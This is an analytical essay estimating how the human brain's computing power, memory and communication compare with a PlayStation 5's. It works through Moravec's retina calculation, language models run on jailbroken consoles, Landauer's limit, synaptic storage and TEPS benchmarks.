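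How much detail a model needs therefore depends on its purpose. A program that only has to do what people do can leave out anything that doesn't affect the results, and for that purpose the arguments for simplification seem stronger than those for 10^21 or more. A copied mind of the kind Pearson forecast would also have to preserve one person's memories and habits, so it would be harder to know which details could safely be left out.

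Several experiments could narrow the range. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed teaching a living pyramidal neuron to recognise handwritten digits, a task that a network like theirs can learn. If the cell succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the simple models, though the computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it could. Researchers could also look for the smallest network that predicts a neuron at each level of accuracy, using the inputs the cell receives in a living animal instead of random ones, but they can't yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once.

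The most direct test would be to simulate a whole small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith was writing, no simulation yet behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. If someone built one, they could remove details one at a time, first the chemistry, then the ion channels, then the exact timing of spikes, and see when the simulation stopped behaving like the real worm.

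## Estimates from programs that do part of the brain's work

In the functional method, the estimator takes a program that already does the job of one part of the brain, counts the operations it uses, and multiplies by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part. This avoids the question of how much biological detail to copy.

This method can give a much lower estimate than modelling neurons, since doing a machine's job often takes far less computation than copying its parts, as in the V100 example. Byrnes gives another example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A programmer who tried to imitate every detail of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz clock, struggled to run its games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. In the 1990s, less exact programs ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs, though some games needed special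 patches.

### Moravec's retina calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate of this kind. He based it on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did similar work.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives the retina about 100 million neurons but only a million output fibres, which form the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. From this he calculated as follows:

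1. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions.
3. Repeating them ten times a second takes 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. Matching the whole brain should therefore take about 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions a second.

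An instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, since it may only compare two numbers or fetch one from memory. If each instruction counts as one operation, Moravec's estimate for the brain equals about 10 PlayStation 5s, about half the 19 that Pearson's remark implies on Sony's headline figure. By the same count, one PlayStation 5 is faster than the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998, which could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars.

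The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole.

### Scaling up from the retina

The fourth step is the weakest, partly because Moravec seems to have got the size of the retina wrong. He describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. At his thickness, its volume would be about half a cubic centimetre, and the brain would be only about 3,000 times as large.

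In a later version, which the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes, Moravec compared weights instead. He estimated that the retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 75,000 times as much, and again rounded the result to 100 million MIPS. But 0.02 grams of tissue spread over 11 square centimetres would make a layer about a fiftieth of a millimetre thick, only one or two cells deep.

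In a 1998 set of comments on Moravec's work, Sandberg raised a different objection. He argued for comparing numbers of neurons because the retina has to be a flat sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Assuming 10^11 to 10^12 neurons in the brain, he calculated that it has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small, but this is backwards, because his ratio is smaller than Moravec's and so gives a lower estimate. With the current count of 86 billion neurons, the ratio is 860.

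| What the brain and retina are compared by | Ratio | Instructions per second for the brain | PlayStation 5 consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, as Moravec gave it | 100,000 | 10^14 | 10 |
| Weight of the processing circuitry, as Moravec gave it | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 7 |
| Volume, with the retina's actual area | 3,000 | 3 × 10^12 | 0.3 |
| Number of neurons | 860 | 8.6 × 10^11 | 0.08 |

Moravec agreed in his reply that the retina was "untypical" and said he would use another structure if he had programs to compare it with. He still preferred volume to neuron counts. Evolution can make two small neurons with the same resources as one twice the size, so he expected it to get as much computing as possible out of each unit of volume. This is a fair point, especially as most of the brain's neurons are the small cells of the cerebellum. He was less sure whether the retina does more or less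 computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed it unusually tightly, which would make his estimate too high. Or the need for transparency may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain can use, which would make his estimate too low.

Moravec's rule, applied with the retina's actual area, implies that a PlayStation 5 is more than three times as fast as a brain. Pearson would therefore be right if the other steps were sound, but the estimates in the first three could easily be too low by as much as the fourth was too high.

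Moravec's program detects edges and movements, but the retina does more. It adjusts to both starlight and midday sun, and it has more than a dozen types of output cell that respond to different features of the image. Ten images a second is also low, since people can see a light flickering 50 times a second. Carlsmith notes that some recent deep neural network models of retinal neurons lead to higher estimates for the brain, though he considers them very weak evidence.

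Vision may need a different amount of computation from other kinds of thinking. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec took his examples of progress from vision, chess, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they expected a shortage of computing power to limit progress. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, which a faster computer would not necessarily solve. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as a great deal of knowledge.

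Sandberg also tried a cross-check that didn't depend on the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons, joined by 10^14 links, and assumed 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike. That comes to 10^16 instructions a second, or 970 PlayStation 5s. But 100 spikes a second is far more than the brain's energy supply allows. At one spike a second, the result falls to 10^14, the same as Moravec's estimate. The match is partly luck, since the numbers of columns and links are both rough guesses.

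In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that computer chess supported his figure for the brain's computing power. He estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or 3 per cent of a brain. The match supports his figure only if Kasparov could use about a thirtieth of his brain's capacity for chess, which may be true but can't be established by a chess match.

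Later chess programs make this check look worse. Christiano remarked in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes tried to reconstruct the reasoning and suggested that a network with fewer than 50 million adjustable connections can do it, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Programmers found better methods after Deep Blue, and each improvement would have lowered an estimate based on chess, even though the brain had not changed. The same could happen to any functional estimate.

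### The visual cortex and other narrow tasks

Image-recognition networks allow a similar calculation for the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. ResNet-152, a network from 2015, picks one of 1,000 labels for a photograph. According to Carlsmith, it uses about 10^10 operations per image. If a person can recognise ten images a second, a computer running the network would need 10^11 FLOP/s to keep up, which is 1 per cent of a PlayStation 5.

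The next step is to decide how much of the brain does this job, and the answer changes the result in direct proportion.

| Share of the brain used to recognise objects | FLOP/s for the whole brain | PlayStation 5 consoles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^12 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10^13 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10^14 | 10 |

The visual cortex takes up much more than 1 per cent of the brain, which seems to favour the top row. But besides labelling objects, it works out how far away they are, how they are moving, and where one ends and the next begins, and neuroscientists do not have a complete list of its functions. If labelling is a small part of its work, one of the lower rows is nearer the truth.

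In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler compared several AI systems, each of which did one narrow task, with the parts of the brain that do something similar. He concluded that machines with a petaflop of computing power "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*). By his estimate, a brain is equivalent to fewer than 97 PlayStation 5s.

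Drexler's comparisons agree with one another, which is some evidence that no single one is badly off, but they could share an error. Each depends on a judgement that the program does roughly what the brain region does. If AI systems in general do easier versions of the brain's tasks, every estimate will be too low. A machine could also have "basic functional capacity" and still lack the programs to use it.

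Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones, for reasons that apply to all of these calculations. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to reproduce the chosen function in full, researchers are unsure what the visual cortex is doing, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He still takes the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not much too low. That seems about right. A program that falls short of a brain region can't show that the region's work takes little computation, but it would be surprising if networks came so close to the brain at recognising objects while the whole brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s.

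### Language models on consoles

Since 2026, people have been able to test consoles on writing text and answering questions, which are much closer to whole human tasks. Hobbyists have run language models on both the PlayStation 4 and the PlayStation 5. The consoles must first be jailbroken, which removes Sony's restrictions on what software they can run.

*Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that a free program called Garlic LLM could run Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a PlayStation 4 without an internet connection. It produced 31 to 39 tokens a second, with a peak of 43. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of a word, so the console wrote about 1,400 to 1,900 words a minute, while most people read around 250.

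The model consists of 9 billion weights, numbers that play much the same role as the strengths of synapses. To choose each token, the program uses nearly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 18 billion operations per token, so the PlayStation 4's 1.84 teraflops would be enough for about 100 tokens a second.

But the console also has to read all those weights from memory for every token. Its memory delivers at most 176 gigabytes a second, so the number of tokens it can produce each second depends on how many bits each weight takes up. Programmers routinely compress the weights by rounding them, which makes the model slightly less accurate.

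| Bits per weight | Size of the model | Fits in the PlayStation 4's 8 GB? | Most tokens per second at 176 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 GB | No | 10 |
| 8 | 9 GB | No | 20 |
| 4 | 4.5 GB | Yes | 39 |
| 3 | 3.4 GB | Yes | 52 |

The reported speeds fit a model with about 4 bits per weight or slightly fewer. Reaching 43 tokens a second requires 3.6 bits or fewer, unless the program gets several tokens from one pass through the weights, for example by guessing a few words ahead and checking them together. At 39 tokens a second, the console does about 0.7 trillion useful operations a second, or 38 per cent of its peak.

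### The PlayStation 5 result

A month earlier, a Reddit user ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with three times as many weights, on a PlayStation 5 at 20.9 tokens a second, according to HardverFokusz's *AI-szerverré alakítottak egy feltört PS5-öt* (2026). The graphics chip used 86 watts. The user built on cobanov's *PS5LM*, which adapts a popular program for running language models to the console, and raised the memory available to it from 6 to 11.4 gigabytes.

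PlayGround.ru's *На взломанной PS5 запустили нейросеть с 27 млрд параметров* notes that the console ran a compressed version of the model. Compression was necessary because 11.4 gigabytes leaves at most 3.4 bits for each of the 27 billion weights. A model that filled that memory could reach 39 tokens a second if bandwidth were the only limit. The console managed about half that, so something else must have slowed it down.

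The most likely cause is unpacking the compressed weights before using them. *BC-250*, a 2026 guide to running language models on an old cryptocurrency-mining board, provides useful evidence on this. The board has as much memory as the PlayStation 5 and an AMD chip that hobbyists associate with the console's. Its owner measured a memory bandwidth of 357 gigabytes a second and a speed of 3.9 teraflops, so a program must do about 11 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A model with 4-bit weights does only 4 operations per byte, so the guide concludes that memory bandwidth limits the speed.

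Memory speed can't be the only limit, however, because the models also ran faster with more compute units. The manufacturer had disabled 16 of the chip's 40 compute units. When the owner switched them on, 11 models sped up by a median of 32 per cent, although the memory was no faster. A heavily compressed model with 32 billion weights sped up by 55 per cent.

Software matters at least as much. The mining board ran Qwen3.5-9B at 31 tokens a second with all its compute units on, so the PlayStation 4 matched it with half the bandwidth. The two models may have been compressed by different amounts, but the PlayStation 4 program also controlled the graphics chip directly. Parreno (2026), in *Jailbroken PS5s Can Run Their Own AI Models Now*, relays a report that the PlayStation 5's main processor produced about one token a minute with the 27-billion-weight model. At peak speed, that processor would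 take 0.06 seconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Perhaps the model did not fit in memory and the console had to keep fetching weights from its drive. The same console ran the same model at two speeds that differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and neither could have been predicted from its specification sheet.

*Ils détournent une PS5 pour faire tourner une IA locale* (Legouge, 2026) reports that some models exceed 100 tokens a second on the PlayStation 5. These must be small models or ones that use only some of their weights at a time. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, divides its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. On the mining board, a model that used 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token generated 79 tokens a second, while one that used all of its 32 billion weights generated 15.

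The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has more memory bandwidth than any of these machines. It reads about a terabyte a second, so it could run a 27-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights at up to about 75 tokens a second.

### What a console's model can do

How fast a model writes is a poor guide to its ability. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* describes a developer who ran a model at nearly 10 tokens a second on a microcontroller that costs less than $10. That is half the PlayStation 5's rate, but the chip's model has only 28.9 million weights and writes simple children's stories. The PlayStation 5's model has more than 900 times as many weights.

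A model with 9 billion weights can hold a conversation, summarise a document, translate, and write short programs. It can also keep track of long texts. In the tests on the mining board, Qwen3.5-9B found all five facts hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens. It is much better than GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. But small models store fewer facts, make more mistakes, and tend to stray from the task when the work is long. The strongest systems of late 2026, which run in data centres, can carry out large programming projects and research-level mathematics.

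Much of the difference in hardware is in memory. GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, has 744 billion weights and takes up about 1.5 terabytes before compression, as much as the memory of 94 PlayStation 5s. Data centre operators spread a model like this across many chips to keep all its weights in fast memory. JustVugg's *colibri* runs it on a home computer with 25 gigabytes of memory by reading groups of weights from the disk as needed. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, calls the result slow but a start. A home machine can therefore run a very capable model, but slowly, which is one reason to specify a speed when asking whether a machine can match a person.

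One could repeat Moravec's calculation with language in place of vision. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. At that pace, a model with 27 billion weights needs 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than 2 per cent of a PlayStation 5. If speaking and understanding take up 1 to 10 per cent of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to 0.2 to 2 PlayStation 5s. As with the calculations for vision, the problem is that the model and the brain regions do different jobs. The model can write in dozens of languages and was trained on more text than any person could read, but a person can hear a new colleague's name once and still know it the following week.

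### Running a model and training it

The models on these consoles cannot learn in that way because their weights are fixed. Their developers set the weights beforehand through training, running each model on a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights after each batch. Training takes far more computation than using the finished model. By the figures Carlsmith cites, ResNet-152 needs 10^10 operations to classify an image but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. At its peak speed, a PlayStation 5 would take a millisecond to classify the image and 11 days to train the model.

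The gap is larger for language models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with 9 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 5.4 × 10^23 operations, which would take a PlayStation 5 1,700 years. A hobbyist can run such a model on a console only because a company with a data centre has already trained it.

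Moravec expected this division of labour. In 1998 he wrote that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the training and then copy the results into every robot sold. He thought robots could do more with less hardware because, unlike animals, they would not each have to learn individually.

The functional estimates for the retina, the visual cortex and language include only the computation needed to run a finished program. Carlsmith's mechanistic range also covers the changes in synapses by which a brain learns, which the brain makes with the same hardware it uses for everything else. A console that gave answers as good as a person's would still be doing only part of a brain's job unless it could also learn from experience.

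Brains also seem to need much less computation to learn than language models do, relative to the computation they use to run. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times lower for a brain. He says he has no good explanation for this difference. It may be possible to train models with much less computation.

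### How little hardware might be enough

Today's models don't show how much hardware a human-level AI would need, because better software might need much less. The lowest figure in this debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on "a home computer from 1995", though he thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

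A PlayStation 5 does several million times as many operations a second as a 286, and about 100,000 times as many as a typical home computer of 1995. If Yudkowsky is right, the console has enough power to run a large number of human-level minds at once. Pearson's claim would then understate the console's power, whereas most critics think the claim overstates it.

Byrnes knows of no written argument for these figures and mentions an objection to the 286. Processing video in real time takes at least a few operations on every point of every image, which is already too much for the chip. Moravec's numbers support the objection. A 286 ticks roughly 10 million times a second, which leaves one tick for each of the 10 million detections the retina makes per second, and Moravec allowed 100 instructions for each. But blind people show that intelligence doesn't require sight, so the objection only rules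 out a machine that also has human vision.

The chip's memory seems a bigger problem. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects this is too little to hold what a person needs to know about the world. With current methods, it is enough for a model that writes children's stories, since the microcontroller's model would just fit at 4 bits per weight. A superintelligence might use the space far better, but it would have to fit a person's working knowledge of physics, language and other people into less than a hundredth of the space taken up by the weights on the PlayStation 4.

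In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 29,000 PlayStation 5s, five years after it was first demonstrated. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090, roughly as powerful as 8 PlayStation 5s, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumed that programmers had already spent a few years making the software more efficient.

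Some of the gap arises because Byrnes and the forecasters were answering different questions. Byrnes suggests that the forecasters may have had larger versions of existing language models in mind, which might pass the Metaculus test by brute force. His own standard, inventing new science as von Neumann did, is harder to meet, and he expects it to require new ideas that would also make the software need less computing power. His 75 per cent still seems too confident while nobody has those ideas. The forecasters' figure looks high as a long-run estimate if they assumed that software would hardly improve, since a model better than GPT-3 was running on a PlayStation 4 six years after GPT-3.

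In the same conversation with Yudkowsky, the researcher Richard Ngo cited OpenAI's finding of a 44-fold improvement over seven years in the efficiency of training image-recognition networks. Applying that rate to running a human-level AI is a stretch. If the computation required kept falling at the same rate, it would drop from the forecasters' 29,000 PlayStation 5s to one in 19 years, and to a home computer from 1995 in 40 years. There may also be a minimum amount of computation that no improvement in software can get below.

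## Energy, memory and communication

Functional estimates can keep falling as software improves, and mechanistic estimates can keep rising as models include more biological detail. The limit method instead uses the brain's energy supply to calculate the most computing the brain could do, whatever its parts are doing.

### Landauer's principle

A computer erases information whenever its new state doesn't reveal its old one. A program that replaces 3 and 4 with their sum has erased something, because 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always takes energy. Erasure leaves the computer with fewer states it might be in, but under the second law of thermodynamics the total disorder of the computer and its surroundings can't fall. The surroundings therefore have to become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The least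 heat possible is

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvins, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. Carlsmith divides the brain's power supply of about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, by this amount and gets a maximum of 7 × 10^21 erased bits a second. That is generous, since some estimates of the brain's power are as low as 10 watts, and perhaps 40 per cent of it goes on upkeep such as making proteins. Allowing for both would lower the maximum to about 2 × 10^21.

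Converting the limit to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary operation takes two numbers and returns one of the same length, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. The multiplication circuits in real chips erase many more in intermediate steps.

| Bits erased per operation | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts | PlayStation 5 consoles |
|---|---|---|
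| 1 | 7 × 10^21 | 680 million |
| 8 (one 8-bit number) | 9 × 10^20 | 87 million |
| 32 (one 32-bit number) | 2 × 10^20 | 20 million |
| About 500 (an 8-bit multiplication in an efficient standard circuit) | 10^19 | 1 million |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for modelling ion channels (10^22) and cell chemistry (10^25) exceed even the limit in the top row. A simulation at that level of detail might really need that much arithmetic, but if the limit holds, most of it would go on reproducing the chemistry and only a little on the work that the chemistry does for the brain. The seven-layer network that imitates a rat neuron comes to 2 × 10^21 for a whole brain, which is below the limit in the top row but above the others.

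### Why the limit is not airtight

Nobody has shown that the brain performs anything like floating-point operations. The limit applies to the arithmetic needed to match a brain only if we assume that the smallest useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and that one floating-point operation is enough to replace that step.

The first assumption could fail, because a computation doesn't have to erase anything. A program that multiplies two numbers can keep one of them beside the product and recover the other by division. In principle, programmers could make any computation reversible in this way, with a modest increase in time and memory. Carlsmith gives the example of splitting a number into its two prime factors. Each such number has only one pair of factors, so the factors preserve all the information in the original number, yet finding them can take an enormous number of operations.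 A brain that computed reversibly could perform far more operations than one would estimate from the bits it erases. Christiano pointed out that if useful reversible mechanisms had evolved, brains might have relied on them from the start.

The brain as a whole seems unlikely to compute reversibly. The physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that perception consists largely of throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye from an approaching rock, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. A typical spike in the cortex also uses more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, though it passes on little more than the fact that the neuron fired. Reversible hardware has to avoid almost all friction and noise, while brains are warm and noisy and send many of their signals by letting chemicals diffuse.

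Dividing the brain's power among its synapses leads to the same point. If 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second, the brain spends about 2 × 10^-13 joules on each, which is 70 million times Landauer's minimum. Each arriving spike would have to be equivalent to 70 million operations for the brain to reach that limit.

A tighter estimate uses ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one floating-point operation, which gives a ceiling of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 1.9 million PlayStation 5s. Cells do some jobs more efficiently than this. By one estimate, the machinery that builds proteins comes within a factor of about ten of Landauer's minimum. But there is no evidence that neurons do most of their computing in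 a similar way.

Carlsmith concludes that a computer is very unlikely to need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match a brain. The arguments he finds most persuasive concern the heat given off by spikes and synapses, and barely use Landauer's principle. The best support for the limit therefore comes from measurements of neurons, although the method was attractive because it needed no theory of how neurons work. The limit is still useful for challenging the highest estimates, but it can't help decide between one console and 10,000, because both are far below it.

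### Twenty watts and two hundred

A PlayStation 5 draws roughly 200 watts in a demanding game, about ten times as much as a brain. At 200 watts and 10.3 teraflops, each of the console's operations takes about 2 × 10^-11 joules, about six billion times Landauer's minimum. If one spike arriving at a synapse counts as one operation, the brain uses a hundredth as much energy per operation. The brain's advantage grows if matching its work takes more operations than that. Matching Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s takes 97 consoles, which would draw about 19 kilowatts, nearly a thousand times as much as a brain.

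None of this is evidence against Pearson's claim, which was about speed. It does suggest that brains evolved under different constraints from those console designers face. An animal has to find enough food to power its brain, while a console runs on mains electricity and is cooled by a fan.

### How much a brain stores

As far as neuroscientists know, the brain keeps most of what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses. If a program stores each strength in one byte, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, which equals the combined memory of 6,250 PlayStation 5s. At the higher count of 10^15 synapses, the total equals the memory of 62,500 consoles.

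The program also has to read those synaptic strengths from memory. At one byte per spike, as in the gaming-card argument, 10^14 spikes a second would take the memory bandwidth of about 220 consoles, and 10^13 would take 22. A single PlayStation 5 can match the lowest estimate of the brain's arithmetic, but it has one six-thousandth of the memory needed to hold the synapses.

The PlayStation 5 also has an 825-gigabyte drive, which is much larger than its memory, so about 120 consoles could store all 100 terabytes. But the drive delivers only 5.5 gigabytes a second. Reading the strengths from drives at the required rate would take 1,800 to 18,000 consoles, about 80 times as many as reading them from memory.

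One byte per synapse is only a convenient assumption. The figure of 4.7 bits is based on measurements by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. Many of the block's synapses sat on spines, small bumps on the receiving dendrite, and a larger spine generally means a stronger synapse.

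The researchers looked for pairs of spines on the same dendrite that received signals from the same neuron's output fibre. Both spines have had the same history of signals, so they should be the same size. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. In the ten pairs they analysed, size typically varied by about 8 per cent, while the largest spine in the block was 60 times the size of the smallest. That range fits about 26 sizes that an observer could tell from their neighbours 69 per cent of the time, which gives the 4.7 bits.

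Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a method that didn't need the 69 per cent threshold. They sorted 288 spines into 24 non-overlapping sizes. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits, but some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1.

Other parts of the brain may store less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* found only five sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, one of the two hippocampal areas it studied. In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) collected measurements from several mammals, including humans, and got 2 to 3 bits for a spine's volume or surface area and 4 to 5 bits for its length. The higher figure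 for length probably has little bearing on memory, since Bartol and colleagues found that the necks of paired spines differed in length even when the heads matched.

None of these figures include the memory needed to record the wiring. A program has to record which neuron each synapse belongs to, while a brain needs no such list because its connections are physically there. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that identifying one of the brain's neurons takes 5 bytes and identifying one of that neuron's terminals takes 2 more. Adding one byte for the synapse's strength gives 8 bytes per synapse.

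| What the program stores for each synapse | Memory for 10^14 synapses | Consoles needed for memory | Consoles needed for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits, as in the dentate gyrus | 25 TB | 1,600 | 6 to 56 |
| 4.1 bits, the lower hippocampal figure | 51 TB | 3,200 | 11 to 110 |
| 4.7 bits, the higher hippocampal figure | 59 TB | 3,700 | 13 to 130 |
| 1 byte | 100 TB | 6,250 | 22 to 220 |
| 8 bytes, with full addresses | 800 TB | 50,000 | 180 to 1,800 |

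The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because most connections are between neighbours and a program could use short local numbers in place of full addresses. But even at 2 bits per synapse and with no addresses, a brain's synapses would still fill the memory of 1,600 consoles.

Press reports give much larger figures. ZME Science's *Human brain can store 10 times more information than previously thought* puts the total at a petabyte or more, which would fill the memory of 62,500 consoles. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that would require 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, more than even the high count. It is also uncertain whether a tiny sample of rat hippocampus represents a human brain. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, Bartol said a precise figure for the whole brain was "a long way off".

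### Comparing communication

The bandwidth figures above assume that a processor has to fetch every synapse's strength from memory. In a brain, each strength is stored at the synapse itself, so only the spikes have to travel. Counting only spikes, Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. The PlayStation 5's memory delivers more than four times the short-distance figure. By this estimate, the console can move more data than a brain does, but it can't simulate a brain synapse by synapse because it would also have to fetch the strengths.

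The communication method uses figures like these to estimate the brain's computing power. If two machines are about equally good at moving information, and nothing else is known about them, the best guess is that they are also about equally good at computing. The V100 graphics chip is better at moving information than the brain, by Christiano's figures, by a factor of 10 over short distances and 300 over long ones. By this reasoning, the brain's computing power should be no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10 PlayStation 5s.

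But the same reasoning gives a very different answer when applied to memory. Carlsmith calculates that storing a brain's synapses at a byte each would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, those chips would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, equal to 29,000 to 290,000 PlayStation 5s. He had not checked Christiano's estimates and gave the method little weight, which seems wise because the answer depends so heavily on which resource is compared.

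### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts took a more systematic approach, using the supercomputer benchmark Graph500. The computer builds a large random network, starts at one point, and finds every point linked to it, then every point linked to those, and so on until it has reached everything it can. It does this search from 64 different starting points. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points. The task involves very little arithmetic, and the computer spends most of the time fetching scattered pieces of information from memory or from other processors.

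A brain can't run the Graph500 benchmark, which scores computers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), so AI Impacts estimated its score by treating neurons as points in a graph, synapses as links, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. When AI Impacts published this estimate in 2015, the best supercomputer score was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. A later Graph500 list gives Japan's Fugaku 1.4 × 10^14 TEPS, well within that range.

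To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found an average of 1.7 billion TEPS for every teraflop. If a brain had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, it would perform roughly 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, equivalent to 1,000 to 37,000 PlayStation 5s.

The TEPS figure is the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate, the same two numbers that begin the mechanistic calculation, so it doesn't independently support a high estimate. A ratio of 1.7 billion TEPS per teraflop means that a supercomputer can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to follow one link. The estimate is high because it applies this ratio, which reflects the design of supercomputers, to the brain. That allows about 590 operations for each spike at a synapse, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100.

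That design also varies between computers. TOP500 (2026), the main ranking of supercomputers, lists Fugaku at 442 petaflops. Combined with its Graph500 score, this gives only 0.3 billion TEPS per teraflop. Using that ratio would raise the estimate for the brain to between 6 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 5,600 to 200,000 PlayStation 5s. The balance can differ just as much between two tasks on one machine. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), China's LineShine, the fastest computer on the June list, reaches 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s) on the ranking's standard test. It reaches a hundredth of that speed on HPCG, a test that depends much more on moving data.

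If the console must also use the 64-bit arithmetic used in supercomputer rankings, AI Impacts' range equals 17,000 to 590,000 consoles. But it would be odd to require that precision for synapses that hold fewer than 5 bits.

Points in the benchmark's networks also have far fewer links than neurons do, averaging 32 against 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this to matter little, because the work depends mainly on the total number of links. A more serious difference is that the fastest programs skip many links to points they have already reached, and the benchmark still counts those links in their scores. A brain simulation has to deliver every spike, even when another has already reached the same neuron.

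It is simpler to leave out FLOP/s and count the links a console could follow each second. If it reads a 5-byte address for each link, its memory bandwidth allows at most 90 billion a second. Matching AI Impacts' range for the brain would then take 200 to 7,100 consoles. This is optimistic because it assumes that the console always reads at full speed, and memory is much slower when a program reads from scattered addresses. The consoles would also have to send spikes to one another. A PlayStation 5's network port carries about 125 megabytes a second, about 1/3,600 of its memory bandwidth, so thousands of consoles would perform much worse than their combined specifications suggest.

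### Hardware and software that move less data

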